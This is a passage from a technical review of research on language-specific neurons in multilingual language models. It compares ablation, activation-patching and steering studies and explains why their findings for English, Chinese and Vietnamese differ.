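| Knowledge questions | Task-solving attention | −10.1 | −8.6 |
| Knowledge questions | Task-solving feed-forward blocks | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Summaries | Generation layers | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The first row is good evidence for an early stage that matters little for English. But the researchers had used Chinese reading comprehension to set the boundaries between stages, so the test was not fully independent.

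The supposedly language-specific neurons in the task-solving layers matter for English too. Zhao and colleagues infer that all languages rely on English there, but the method may equally have selected general-purpose neurons. In Mistral, switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered English mathematics by 6.8 points, nearly as much as the 7.8-point drop in the table for the selected neurons. The evidence from Vicuna is stronger, because English lost 13.2 points when the selected neurons were switched off, compared with 2.0 for random ones.

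The evidence is weakest for the generation stage. Switching off its neurons lowered Mistral's score on non-English summaries by only 1.5 points, from 25.8, whereas switching off language-specific neurons throughout the model almost eliminated its ability to write them. Either other neurons can substitute for the late ones, or much of the damage comes from earlier layers.

The study's results also differ from Tang and colleagues' in the middle of the network. Its language-specific neurons become scarcer there only in the attention blocks, while their number in the feed-forward blocks stays fairly constant. LAPE, which is applied only to feed-forward neurons, identifies few in the middle. The two methods can select different neurons because a neuron can contribute a lot to French and still fire just as often for other languages.

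Finally, the researchers trained only the selected neurons of Mistral, on 400 Wikipedia documents per language. Average scores over the four tasks rose from 21.7 to 23.4 in Arabic and from 15.1 to 16.9 in Swahili, while training random neurons did not help. The English score also rose, from 41.1 to 44.6, without any English training text. This gain is surprising if the neurons really are specific to other languages.

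### Language before content

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) examines at what depth a model's output language becomes fixed, and whether this happens before or after the content is fixed. Qian and Scherrer found sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run at the same layer, then let the model continue. They did this separately for each layer tested.

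A change in the output could come from the sentence's meaning or only from an instruction to write English. To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer also copied vectors from unrelated sentences. If a vector from an unrelated sentence has the same effect, it must be supplying something other than content.

In Gemma-3-4B, a model with 34 layers, copying a vector from a translation into English had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain in similarity to the correct English translation rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. When the vector came from an unrelated sentence, the gain rose from 7.8 to 28.5. The model had switched to English, but the vector's content made no difference.

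Content began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. When both translations had the same target language, so that no switch was possible, using the right sentence scored 0.4 points higher than using an unrelated one at layer 16 and 4.4 points higher at layer 17. The change was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test. Copying the vector for the same question from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With vectors from unrelated questions, accuracy never rose much above the 25% expected from guessing.

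If the copied vector came from a translation into a language other than English, the output mostly switched only at layers 22 to 24. Two other models showed the same order:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 (47% of depth) | 18 (56%) | 13 (41%) |
| Transfer of content | 17 (50%) | 19 (59%) | 14 (44%) |
| Switch to a specific other language | 24 (71%) | 28 (88%) | 24 (75%) |

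These depths agree fairly well with logit lens results from LLaMA-2 70B, where English emerged at 51% of the depth and Chinese overtook it at 89%. The agreement is useful because the logit lens only reads the vectors, while the other method changes them.

The last row of the table is less certain than the others because it comes from pairs of closely related target languages, where copying the vector rarely switched the output. At most 12% of outputs switched between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. The steps were also less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English built up over several layers. The experiment changed only the vector at the last token, so it shows when information becomes usable there, which may be some time after the model computes it.

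The switch to English did not seem to depend on a handful of units. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder to split Gemma's vectors into features. The autoencoder represents each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Changing three to seven language-related features per layer produced English in at most 5% of outputs, whereas copying the whole vector produced it in 76–97%. A larger or better-chosen set of features might still cause the switch, and the experiment did not test individual neurons.

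### How the pattern forms during training

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed BLOOM through its training, mainly in a small version with 560 million parameters and 24 layers. At several stages, they trained a simple classifier to identify a text's language from each layer's vectors. After 1,000 training steps, the classifier was accurate at every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. The early layers had lost some of their language information. This fits with LAPE finding few language-specific neurons in the first layers of the larger BLOOM.

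Riemenschneider and Frank also looked for neurons that respond to concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts, they ranked neurons by how well their activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept, and repeated this with translations of the same sentences. Early in training, the top neurons for a concept mostly differed between languages. By the end, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept, with the greatest overlap in layers 10 to 17.

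They then set the "earthquake" neurons found with Spanish text to the values typical of sentences about earthquakes, and let the model write without a prompt. With 10,000 steps of training, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish, but with 400,000 it mostly wrote about them in English. Neurons found with Swahili text did not produce Swahili at any stage of training, so sharing concepts across languages does not guarantee that a model can express them equally well in every language.

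Riemenschneider and Frank interpret this as compression, in which a model with limited capacity saves space by merging separate versions of the same concept. Their results are consistent with this interpretation, but they did not vary a model's capacity while keeping everything else the same.

### Neurons that every language uses

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, measured sharing one example at a time. They gave BLOOMZ-7B, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, the same input in ten languages and recorded which neurons were active at the last token. A neuron could be active in all ten languages, in several, in exactly one or in none. They then switched off each group in turn. The table shows accuracy on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

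| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| Active in all languages | 9.9% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Active in several | 10.3% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Active in one | 3.1% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Random | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 50.4 |

Switching off the neurons common to all languages severely damaged performance in every language. Accuracy fell below the 33% or so expected from guessing among three answers, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers. Switching off the neurons active in only one language had little effect.

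This does not directly contradict the earlier ablations, because the two methods classify neurons differently. Wang and colleagues classify a neuron as active in one language based on a single example, and almost no neuron stayed in the same group across a whole test set. LAPE instead averages over a large body of text. The types of neurons involved also varied by task. Completing sentences about capital cities involved more neurons active in one or several languages, while the sentence-comparison task relied more on those common to all ten.

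The number of neurons two languages shared also didn't closely follow how related the languages are. On the capital-cities task, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers. The links Tang and colleagues found, such as the one between French and Spanish, involved only the small minority of neurons with strong language preferences.

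## Does a language depend on the neurons that fire for it?

Finding candidate neurons by their firing rates takes little compute, but a neuron can fire often for a language and contribute little to it. Three studies from 2026 chose neurons in other ways and then measured the effect of removing them. Le and Li traced how much each neuron contributed to the output. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full range of a neuron's activations across languages. Wu, Zhao and Chen, in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, estimated how strongly each neuron affects the loss, and repeated the test in 17 models. All three studies found neurons whose removal hurts one language more than others, but their results differ for English and Chinese, the two languages they all tested.

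### Tracing contributions back from the output

Le and Li call their method CRANE. It relies on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the credit for an output among the neurons that produced it. The calculation starts from the model's score for an output and moves back one layer at a time. At each step it splits the credit, or relevance, among the units below according to what they contributed, so the total never changes:

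total relevance in layer l = total relevance in layer l − 1

A neuron that fires strongly but has little influence on the prediction should therefore receive little relevance.

One might expect Le and Li to pick the neurons with the highest relevance for each language. Instead, they look at how a neuron's relevance varies over many texts in that language, using a statistic called kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ ÷ σ⁴

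Here R is the neuron's relevance for one text, μ is its mean over all texts and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from a few extreme texts. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. If its relevance is 1 on only one text in a hundred, the kurtosis is 98. Le and Li normalise these values within each layer and look for neurons that score high for one language and low for the others.

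Kurtosis is an odd criterion for a study about necessity because it doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes. Multiplying all of a neuron's relevance values by a thousand leaves its kurtosis unchanged. Selecting by kurtosis also favours neurons that matter only rarely over neurons that contribute steadily to every Vietnamese sentence. Le and Li use it only to find candidates, which they then test by ablation, and they acknowledge that other statistics might work better.

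For the ablation, they set the chosen neurons' outputs to zero in LLaMA-2 7B. They measured English with MMLU (questions on many school and university subjects), Chinese with C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) and Vietnamese with Belebele (reading comprehension). To summarise the results, they propose a score called LangSpec-F1:

precision = target's drop ÷ (target's drop + largest drop in another language)

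recall = target's drop ÷ target's original score

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Switching off the Vietnamese neurons cut Vietnamese accuracy from 37.22% to 22.33%, a drop of 14.89 points. English suffered the larger of the other two drops, 10.62 points, from 45.79% to 35.17%. Precision is 14.89 ÷ 25.51, or 0.58, and recall is 14.89 ÷ 37.22, or 0.40, which gives a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47. This is the highest value in the table of accuracies, where each random set matches the size of the set for the language in brackets:

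| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
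| Random (English) | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random (Chinese) | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random (Vietnamese) | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

The neurons LAPE finds look irrelevant here. Removing them never changed accuracy by more than 1.2 points, and removing random neurons hurt accuracy more in all nine comparisons. CRANE clearly finds neurons that matter more, though it is less certain whether they are specific to particular languages.

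A precision of 0.5 means that the damage to another language equals the damage to the target, so 0.58 is modest. The rule that off-target damage must be at most a third of on-target damage requires a precision of at least 0.75. The English and Vietnamese sets also had nearly the same effect on English (34.8% and 35.2%) and on Chinese (28.0% and 28.2%). They differed only in their effect on Vietnamese, by 5.8 points, so most of the damage from either set seems to be general. The Chinese set did worse than random neurons at targeting Chinese. It lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points and the Vietnamese score by 3.8, whereas the random set lowered the Chinese score by 3.1.

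The tests are also a problem. All three offer four answers per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the intact model scored only 10 to 21 points above that. Disabling the English set cut this margin by 53% in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese, so it hurt English least. Each language also has a different test, so a drop on Belebele, the Vietnamese one, could reflect poorer reading comprehension in general as easily as poorer Vietnamese.

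The best evidence for CRANE comes from a follow-up in which Le and Li removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model, without selecting them again. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. That gives a precision of 0.80, which passes the one-third rule, but LangSpec-F1 fell to 0.43 because it also rises with the size of the drop. GPT-4o also graded the chat model's written answers out of 10. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese grade from 7.0 to 4.9 and Chinese from 6.8 to 5.5, but English only from 8.0 to 7.9. Removing the English set lowered the Vietnamese grade further, to 3.2. The chat results have no random control, but they are consistent with Vietnamese having some neurons of its own and also relying heavily on the "English" ones.

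### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* goes back to activations but uses more of the information in them. LAPE keeps only whether a gate value is above zero. The newer method draws up a histogram of a neuron's gate values for each language, from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and measures how much two languages' histograms overlap:

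overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

Here p and q are the densities of the activation value v in the two languages. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Suppose a neuron's values are spread evenly between 1.5 and 3.5 on Vietnamese text and between 0 and 2 on text in every other language. Both densities equal 0.5 over their ranges, and the ranges overlap only from 1.5 to 2, so the overlap is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. LAPE would reject this neuron because it fires on every token in every language, which gives the maximum entropy.

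The method then splits the languages into two groups, choosing the split that makes the largest overlap between the groups as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold, about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, it assigns the neuron to the smaller group. The neuron is called single-language if that group has one language and shared if it has two or three. Of the model's roughly 458,000 neurons, 2,972 were single-language and 654 were shared.

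The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron with their neurons as with LAPE's, averaged over seven languages. On the translated sentences of the FLORES+ test set, it did 5.4 times as much. The average damage was 1.20 nats for the target language and 0.006 nats for the others.

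With an off-target average this small, it is unlikely that any one language was badly damaged when another was the target. Seven targets with six other languages each make 42 off-target results, so an average of 0.006 nats adds up to about 0.25 nats. Even if nearly all of that came from one result, it would be less than a third of the damage to English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese or Japanese when that language was the target. Those five almost certainly have modules in the strict sense, for text prediction and among these seven languages.

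The intervention might exaggerate the damage, since the method selects neurons whose averages differ between languages and then moves them by exactly that difference. To check, the researchers shifted random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 nats on both the target language and the other languages. The damage therefore depends on which neurons are moved, not just on how far.

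LAPE fails to find the neurons that English depends on in large models as well as small ones. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, removing the English neurons that LAPE selected raised the English loss by 0.23 nats, while removing those that the new method selected raised it by 1.49 nats.

Chinese shares most of its neurons with Japanese. Only 27 neurons are specific to Chinese, while 247 are specific to Japanese, and removing those 247 raised the loss on Japanese by 1.60 nats. Japanese probably has more neurons of its own because it mixes Chinese characters with two other scripts, while written Chinese has few features that Japanese lacks. The shared group also appeared in Aya-23-8B, where removing the Chinese-only neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 0.25 nats, but removing all the neurons associated with Chinese raised it by 2.36.

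### Zero or average?

The English result depends almost entirely on how the researchers switched the neurons off. The table shows the rise in loss on the target language, in nats, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Language | LAPE neurons set to zero | LAPE neurons set to average | New neurons set to zero | New neurons set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| Chinese | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
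| French | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Spanish | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| Vietnamese | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Indonesian | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 1.72 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 1.60 |

A neuron's activation on a token is its average plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, for attention heads, that setting a unit to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its average removes only the deviation. The effect of using an average depends on which text it comes from. If researchers set a Vietnamese neuron to its average on Vietnamese text, the neuron would keep its usual contribution to Vietnamese and lose only its variation from token to token. Setting it to its average on other languages would remove that usual contribution too.

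*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. For example, the English neurons average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages, so setting them to zero hardly changes anything when the model reads English. If anything, it should disturb the other languages, because it pushes these neurons towards their English level. Setting them to 0.69, their average on other languages, makes the loss on English text jump.

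This explanation doesn't account for every result in the table. The new method's Spanish neurons average −0.01 on other languages, which is almost zero, yet the two interventions gave 0.17 and 1.84 nats. A few neurons with high values outside Spanish may account for most of the difference, since about 2% of the Spanish set has a negative average on Spanish text, as does most of the English set on English text.

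The choice of intervention also affects the comparison between methods. Recalculating the damage per neuron from the zero columns reduces the new method's advantage over LAPE from 4.9 times to about 2.4. LAPE then does slightly more total damage, an average of 0.41 nats against 0.37, although it removes more neurons. The researchers argue that each method needs a matching intervention, because zero suits a method that defines "active" as above zero, while the other languages' average suits one that compares distributions. That is reasonable, but part of the new method's advantage then comes from the intervention.

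The two interventions often agree. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares them on grammar tests and reports correlations of 0.99 or more in five models, including Llama and Mistral, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was only 0.54 in GPT-2, where average activations are often not close to zero. The interventions are more likely to disagree for language-specific neurons, because researchers pick these neurons for having different typical values in different languages.

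Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also argue that setting a neuron to zero does not truly turn it off. In Llama 3.1, setting LAPE's Vietnamese neurons to zero reduced exact answers on a reading test from 41% to 32%, while setting them to a low value (the 10th percentile of their activations) reduced exact answers to 10%. But the larger drop is not evidence that the low value removes the neurons' effect more cleanly, because it may hurt by sending a misleading signal. The order also reversed for Hindi, where zero gave 23% and the low value 37%.

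*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that both kinds of replacement can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. The model may then fail because its internal state is abnormal rather than because it needed those neurons. The study avoids this problem by taking replacement values from a contrasting input. Its main result, that removing a domain's neurons hurts performance in that domain more than in others, held under all three methods, so a strong effect need not depend on which method is used.

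### Strong on perplexity, weak on accuracy

Tang and colleagues showed that LAPE's neurons have clear effects on perplexity, but the neurons hardly affect the accuracies Le and Li measured. The way accuracy is tested explains much of this difference. In one common version of Belebele, researchers compute the log-probability the model gives each of four options and take the highest as its answer. Suppose the options score −20, −23, −24 and −26, and an ablation makes Vietnamese text harder to predict, lowering each score by 5. The perplexity of the Vietnamese text rises sharply, but the first option still scores highest. Because all four options are in the same language, damage to the language as a whole tends to lower their scores by similar amounts, and accuracy changes only if the damage changes which option scores highest.

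The gap between the effects on perplexity and on accuracy is large for the distribution-aware neurons. Removing the 199 Vietnamese ones multiplied perplexity on Vietnamese text by more than 5, but lowered accuracy on Vietnamese Belebele by only 6.8 points. Across seven languages, accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points from 47.0%, which is 22% of the margin above guessing. The model therefore kept most of its ability to answer questions about a text in the language whose neurons were removed.

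Scores tend to drop more on tests that require the model to write something. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out its reasoning, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports an average on-target drop of 9.4 points for the neurons its new method identifies and 7.0 for LAPE's. The Japanese score fell by 23.6 points with LAPE's 871 Japanese neurons and by 15.2 with the new method's 247.

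Mondal and colleagues found a similar contrast when they set LAPE's neurons to zero in versions of Llama 3.1 they had trained on each task in English. Accuracy on XNLI, where the model picks one of three labels for a pair of sentences, fell by only 0.7 points in Vietnamese, 0.6 in Hindi and 1.5 in Urdu. On XQuAD, where it must copy the answer from a passage, exact matches fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. They conclude that zeroing does not significantly degrade task performance, which fits their XNLI results but not their XQuAD results.

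Intervening on one language's features can lower accuracy in another language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* includes a test in which the model chooses between two readings of a sentence. Intervening on English features in every layer of a small Llama model cut its English accuracy from 81% to 52%, about the level of guessing. Intervening on Japanese or Portuguese features had the same effect on English accuracy, but intervening on French features did not change it.

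Results for LAPE still conflict directly. Removing the Vietnamese neurons it identifies lowered Vietnamese Belebele accuracy by 4.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Le and Li saw accuracy rise by 1.1 points in LLaMA-2 7B. That rise is well within chance, since 900 questions at 37% accuracy give a standard error of about 1.6 points. Le and Li also replaced the neurons' activations with zeros instead of averages, and used an older model that was not far above guessing. Their near-zero scores for LAPE are better read as a failure to detect an effect than as proof that there is none.

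### Seventeen models, two languages

Wu, Zhao and Chen tested whether the pattern holds across models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen2.5-72B, in five families. They ranked neurons by gradient times activation:

score = average of | a × ∂NLL/∂a |

The gradient ∂NLL/∂a is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's activation a, so multiplying it by a gives a quick estimate of how much the loss would change if a were set to zero. They ranked neurons on 32 Chinese and 32 English sentences, set the top fraction to zero, and measured the loss on 12 other sentences in each language.

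Removing Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. The difference ranged from 1.0 nats in Qwen3-14B to 9.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was stable whether 0.05% or 1% of neurons were removed. Removing English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five models. In Llama-3.1-70B, it hurt Chinese more, by an estimated 4.2 nats, but the difference was not significant.

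This asymmetry could arise because Chinese is easier to damage. Suppose any ablation hurts Chinese by an extra amount f, and real selectivity adds s in each direction. The Chinese neurons will then show a difference of s + f and the English neurons s − f, and adding the two cancels f. For Llama-3.1-70B, 8.8 and −4.2 add up to 4.6, so s is 2.3 nats and f is 6.5. On this simple model, most of the apparent Chinese selectivity is fragility. Wu and colleagues calculated the same sum, which statisticians call an interaction, and found it significantly above zero in every model, so the selectivity is real but smaller than the Chinese figures alone suggest.

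The largest effects suggest that setting neurons to zero disrupts the model's processing as well as removing knowledge of a language. On one Chinese sentence, Llama-3.1-8B's loss rose by 10.7 nats per token, compared with 0.5 on an English one. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8 nats, so unless the Chinese sentence was almost perfectly predictable beforehand, the damaged model did worse than even guessing because it confidently predicted the wrong tokens. That is a larger loss than one would expect from missing knowledge of Chinese alone. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the test with averages and more sentences.

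Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more strongly each neuron fires for one language than for the other. With this ranking, selectivity was significant in seven models for Chinese and in seven for English. The asymmetry therefore disappears, although they describe it as a flip. With only 12 test sentences per language, a few results could easily have crossed the significance threshold in either direction.

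### What survives a change of method

Set side by side, the studies agree on little about English or Chinese:

| Study and ranking | Value used for ablation | English neurons | Chinese neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Li, relevance | Zero | Damage all three languages | Damage Chinese less than random neurons do |
| Distribution-aware study, overlap | Average over other languages | Damage English almost alone | Mostly shared, chiefly with Japanese |
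| Wu and colleagues, gradient × activation | Zero | Selective in 5 of 17 models | Selective in 17 of 17 |
| Wu and colleagues, activation difference | Zero | Selective in 7 of 9 | Selective in 7 of 9 |

Some of these conflicts have simple explanations. Wu and colleagues compared Chinese only with English, so their study counts a neuron that serves both Chinese and Japanese as Chinese. Gradient times activation also gives a low score to any neuron whose activation is near zero, and the distribution-aware method found many of its English neurons among these. Setting such a neuron to zero would do little even if it were selected. Relevance propagation has much the same limitation, because its usual rules assign relevance in proportion to activation.

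Results also depend on where activation is measured. A gated neuron's final value, unlike the gate alone, is positive about half the time in every language, so firing rates based on it carry almost no information. In the distribution-aware study, selecting neurons by this value instead of the gate reduced LAPE's ratio of on-target to off-target damage from 23 to 4.5, and that of the study's own method from 274 to 194. Conclusions about expert families similarly depend on the test corpus and the metric.

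The neurons that more than one method finds are the most selective. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE and the overlap method both found 989 neurons. Removing these did about 200 times as much damage to the target language as to other languages, and raised the target language's loss by 0.27 nats. Removing the 1,983 neurons that only the overlap method found raised it by 0.30 nats, but removing both groups together raised it by 1.20, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Each group seems to partly compensate when the other is removed, so an ablation that misses half of a language's neurons may badly underestimate how much the language depends on them.

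Wu and colleagues conclude from their audit only that some language-specific structure can be located in most models. The other ablation studies support this for text prediction. Averaged over languages, removing a language's neurons raises the loss more on that language than on the rest, whether researchers choose the neurons by firing rate or by overlap. Claims about a particular language are less well supported, and the results are most consistent for Vietnamese. On the same Vietnamese reading test, accuracy fell by 4.6 points without LAPE's neurons, 6.8 without the overlap method's and 14.9 without CRANE's. Only Le and Li's own trial of LAPE showed no loss.

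## Can a language be switched on or improved through its neurons?

Raising the activations of a language's neurons can often make a model write in that language, but it rarely improves the model's ability in the language. Researchers do this to test whether the neurons are sufficient as well as necessary, checking which language the model writes in and whether its translations and answers improve.

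### Holding neurons at one language's values

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a simple language detector. They took 500 texts in each of six languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese) and averaged the neuron's value over each text. To score a neuron for German, they sorted all 3,000 texts by this average and computed the ranking's average precision, which is 1 if every German text comes first and about 1/6 if the order is unrelated to German.

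For each language, they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. The lowest-ranked neurons have unusually low values on that language. They define neurons broadly, counting 1.36 million in LLaMA-2 7B. That is nearly four times the number in its feed-forward blocks, so the total must include values from elsewhere, such as the attention blocks.

In the smallest model, no two languages shared more than 5% of their 2,000 neurons. The ranking keeps this figure low, because a neuron can't put both all the French texts and all the Spanish texts first. The overlap also didn't depend on how closely related the languages were. French shared 93 neurons with Chinese and 57 with Spanish.

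Kojima and colleagues then held the 2,000 neurons at their median values for the target language and let the model write 100 texts from nothing but a start-of-text marker. The table shows the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages:

| Model | Share of neurons changed | No change | Highest-ranked only | Lowest-ranked only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 0.90% | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
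| BLOOM 1.7B | 0.45% | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.15% | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

The weak effect in LLaMA-2 may be due to its size, since 2,000 neurons are a much smaller share of its total, or to its overwhelmingly English training data. The lowest-ranked neurons had a large effect. In BLOOM, the highest-ranked Chinese neurons produced Chinese in 1% of texts and the lowest-ranked in 89%. LAPE looks for neurons that fire more often for a language, so it would tend to miss the lowest-ranked ones.

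A language identification program scored the texts without checking whether they made sense. One of XGLM's Spanish texts was just a list of South American countries, several of them repeated.

### Adding instead of replacing

Holding a neuron at a fixed value erases its variation from token to token. *Language Arithmetics* tests a gentler method, which adds to the target language's neurons and multiplies those of the source language by zero:

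target-language neuron: a ← a + b

source-language neuron: a ← 0 × a

Here a is the neuron's activation and b is its average activation on text in the target language. The study covers 21 languages and four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse. Its main test, "language forcing", puts six simple questions to a model, such as "Where are you from?", and tries to get the answer in a language other than that of the question. The prompt doesn't mention the target language. These are the success rates in Llama-3.1-8B, with neurons selected by LAPE:

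| Intervention | Top 1% of neurons | Top 5% of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Add to target neurons only | 30.5% | 43.3% |
| Add to target neurons, set source neurons to zero | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace target neurons with their average, set source neurons to zero | 35.7% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference between the target's average and other languages' average, set source neurons to zero | 40.5% | 51.2% |

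Adding worked better than replacing, and suppressing the source language helped in every case. The best setting still failed on nearly half of these very simple questions.

Languages with plenty of training data, such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, were easier to force than those with little. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, has figures for individual languages. It puts 70 open-ended questions to an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B in each of 32 languages, and steers the answers into each of the 32. It also rates each language's resources on a scale where 5 is the highest. Averaging its results for LAPE neurons by this rating gives a steep gradient:

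| Resource level | Number of languages | Answers in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 78% |
| 4 | 12 | 93% |
| 5 | 7 | 95% |

Tibetan and Maltese did worst, at 4% and 13%. Script made almost no difference on average, with 80% for languages in the Latin alphabet and 81% for the rest.

*Language Arithmetics* reports more language-specific neurons for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but this difference depends on the threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the published counts average 706 neurons for these languages and 367 for the others when LAPE selects the top 1%. At 5%, the setting that steered best, the averages are 2,629 and 2,604. Maltese, which uses the Latin alphabet, has 5,043 neurons at that setting, more than any language except Tibetan.

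Related languages share many of their neurons. At the 1% setting, Swedish and Danish shared 290, at least two thirds of each language's set, and Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250. Turning up the Danish neurons therefore also turns up most of the Swedish ones. This may be why *CLaS-Bench* reports a success rate of only 38% for Danish, against 86% for Swedish. Steering has also failed to induce dialects of Arabic, which are even more closely related.

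*Language Arithmetics* also suppressed languages one after another while Llama-3.1-8B answered 70 questions in English. With the English neurons suppressed, some answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. When French was suppressed as well, the model mostly switched to Russian, and after several more languages were suppressed, it switched to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers remained in English throughout. Setting the neurons to zero was not enough to produce these switches, so the paper set them to −1, and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Values that negative may disrupt more than the choice of language.

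### When the prompt already names the language

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, tested 18 languages in six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 families. They averaged each LAPE neuron's activation over each sentence in the target language, then held the neuron at the highest of these averages. They report that this shifted the three smaller models towards the target language in over 90% of cases.

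That figure measures a shift in probability towards the language, which is weaker than writing in it. Given an unfinished English sentence about Dublin being the capital of a country, for example, the test is whether the Chinese name for Ireland became more probable relative to the English one. Even a small rise counts, so the model might still answer in English. When the prompts were in Indonesian, setting the English neurons to zero should have suppressed English, but on this measure it shifted the models towards English in 84–100% of cases.

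Translation is a better test because it requires the right language and the right content. Both Kojima and colleagues and Rahmanisa and colleagues had models translate from English with two kinds of prompt, one naming the target language and the other asking only for a translation into "a target language". The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

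| Model and target language | Unnamed, no steering | Unnamed, steered | Named, no steering | Named, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, German | 2.6 | 17.7 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Japanese | 0.3 | 10.4 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Portuguese | 1.3 | 25.3 | 36.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish | 0.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Thai | 0.3 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 19.3 |

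In the German, Japanese and Portuguese rows, steering helps when the prompt doesn't name the language, but less than naming it would. When the prompt does name it, steering makes the translation worse. This was the usual result in Rahmanisa and colleagues' experiments, where amplification lowered BLEU in 66 of 96 combinations of model and named language. Turkish is an exception, with a gain of nearly five points.

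Steering fails in the last two rows for different reasons. Qwen can barely translate into Swahili even when asked to, so there was little ability for steering to bring out. Gemma translates into Thai fairly well when asked, but turning up its Thai neurons did not get it to do so.

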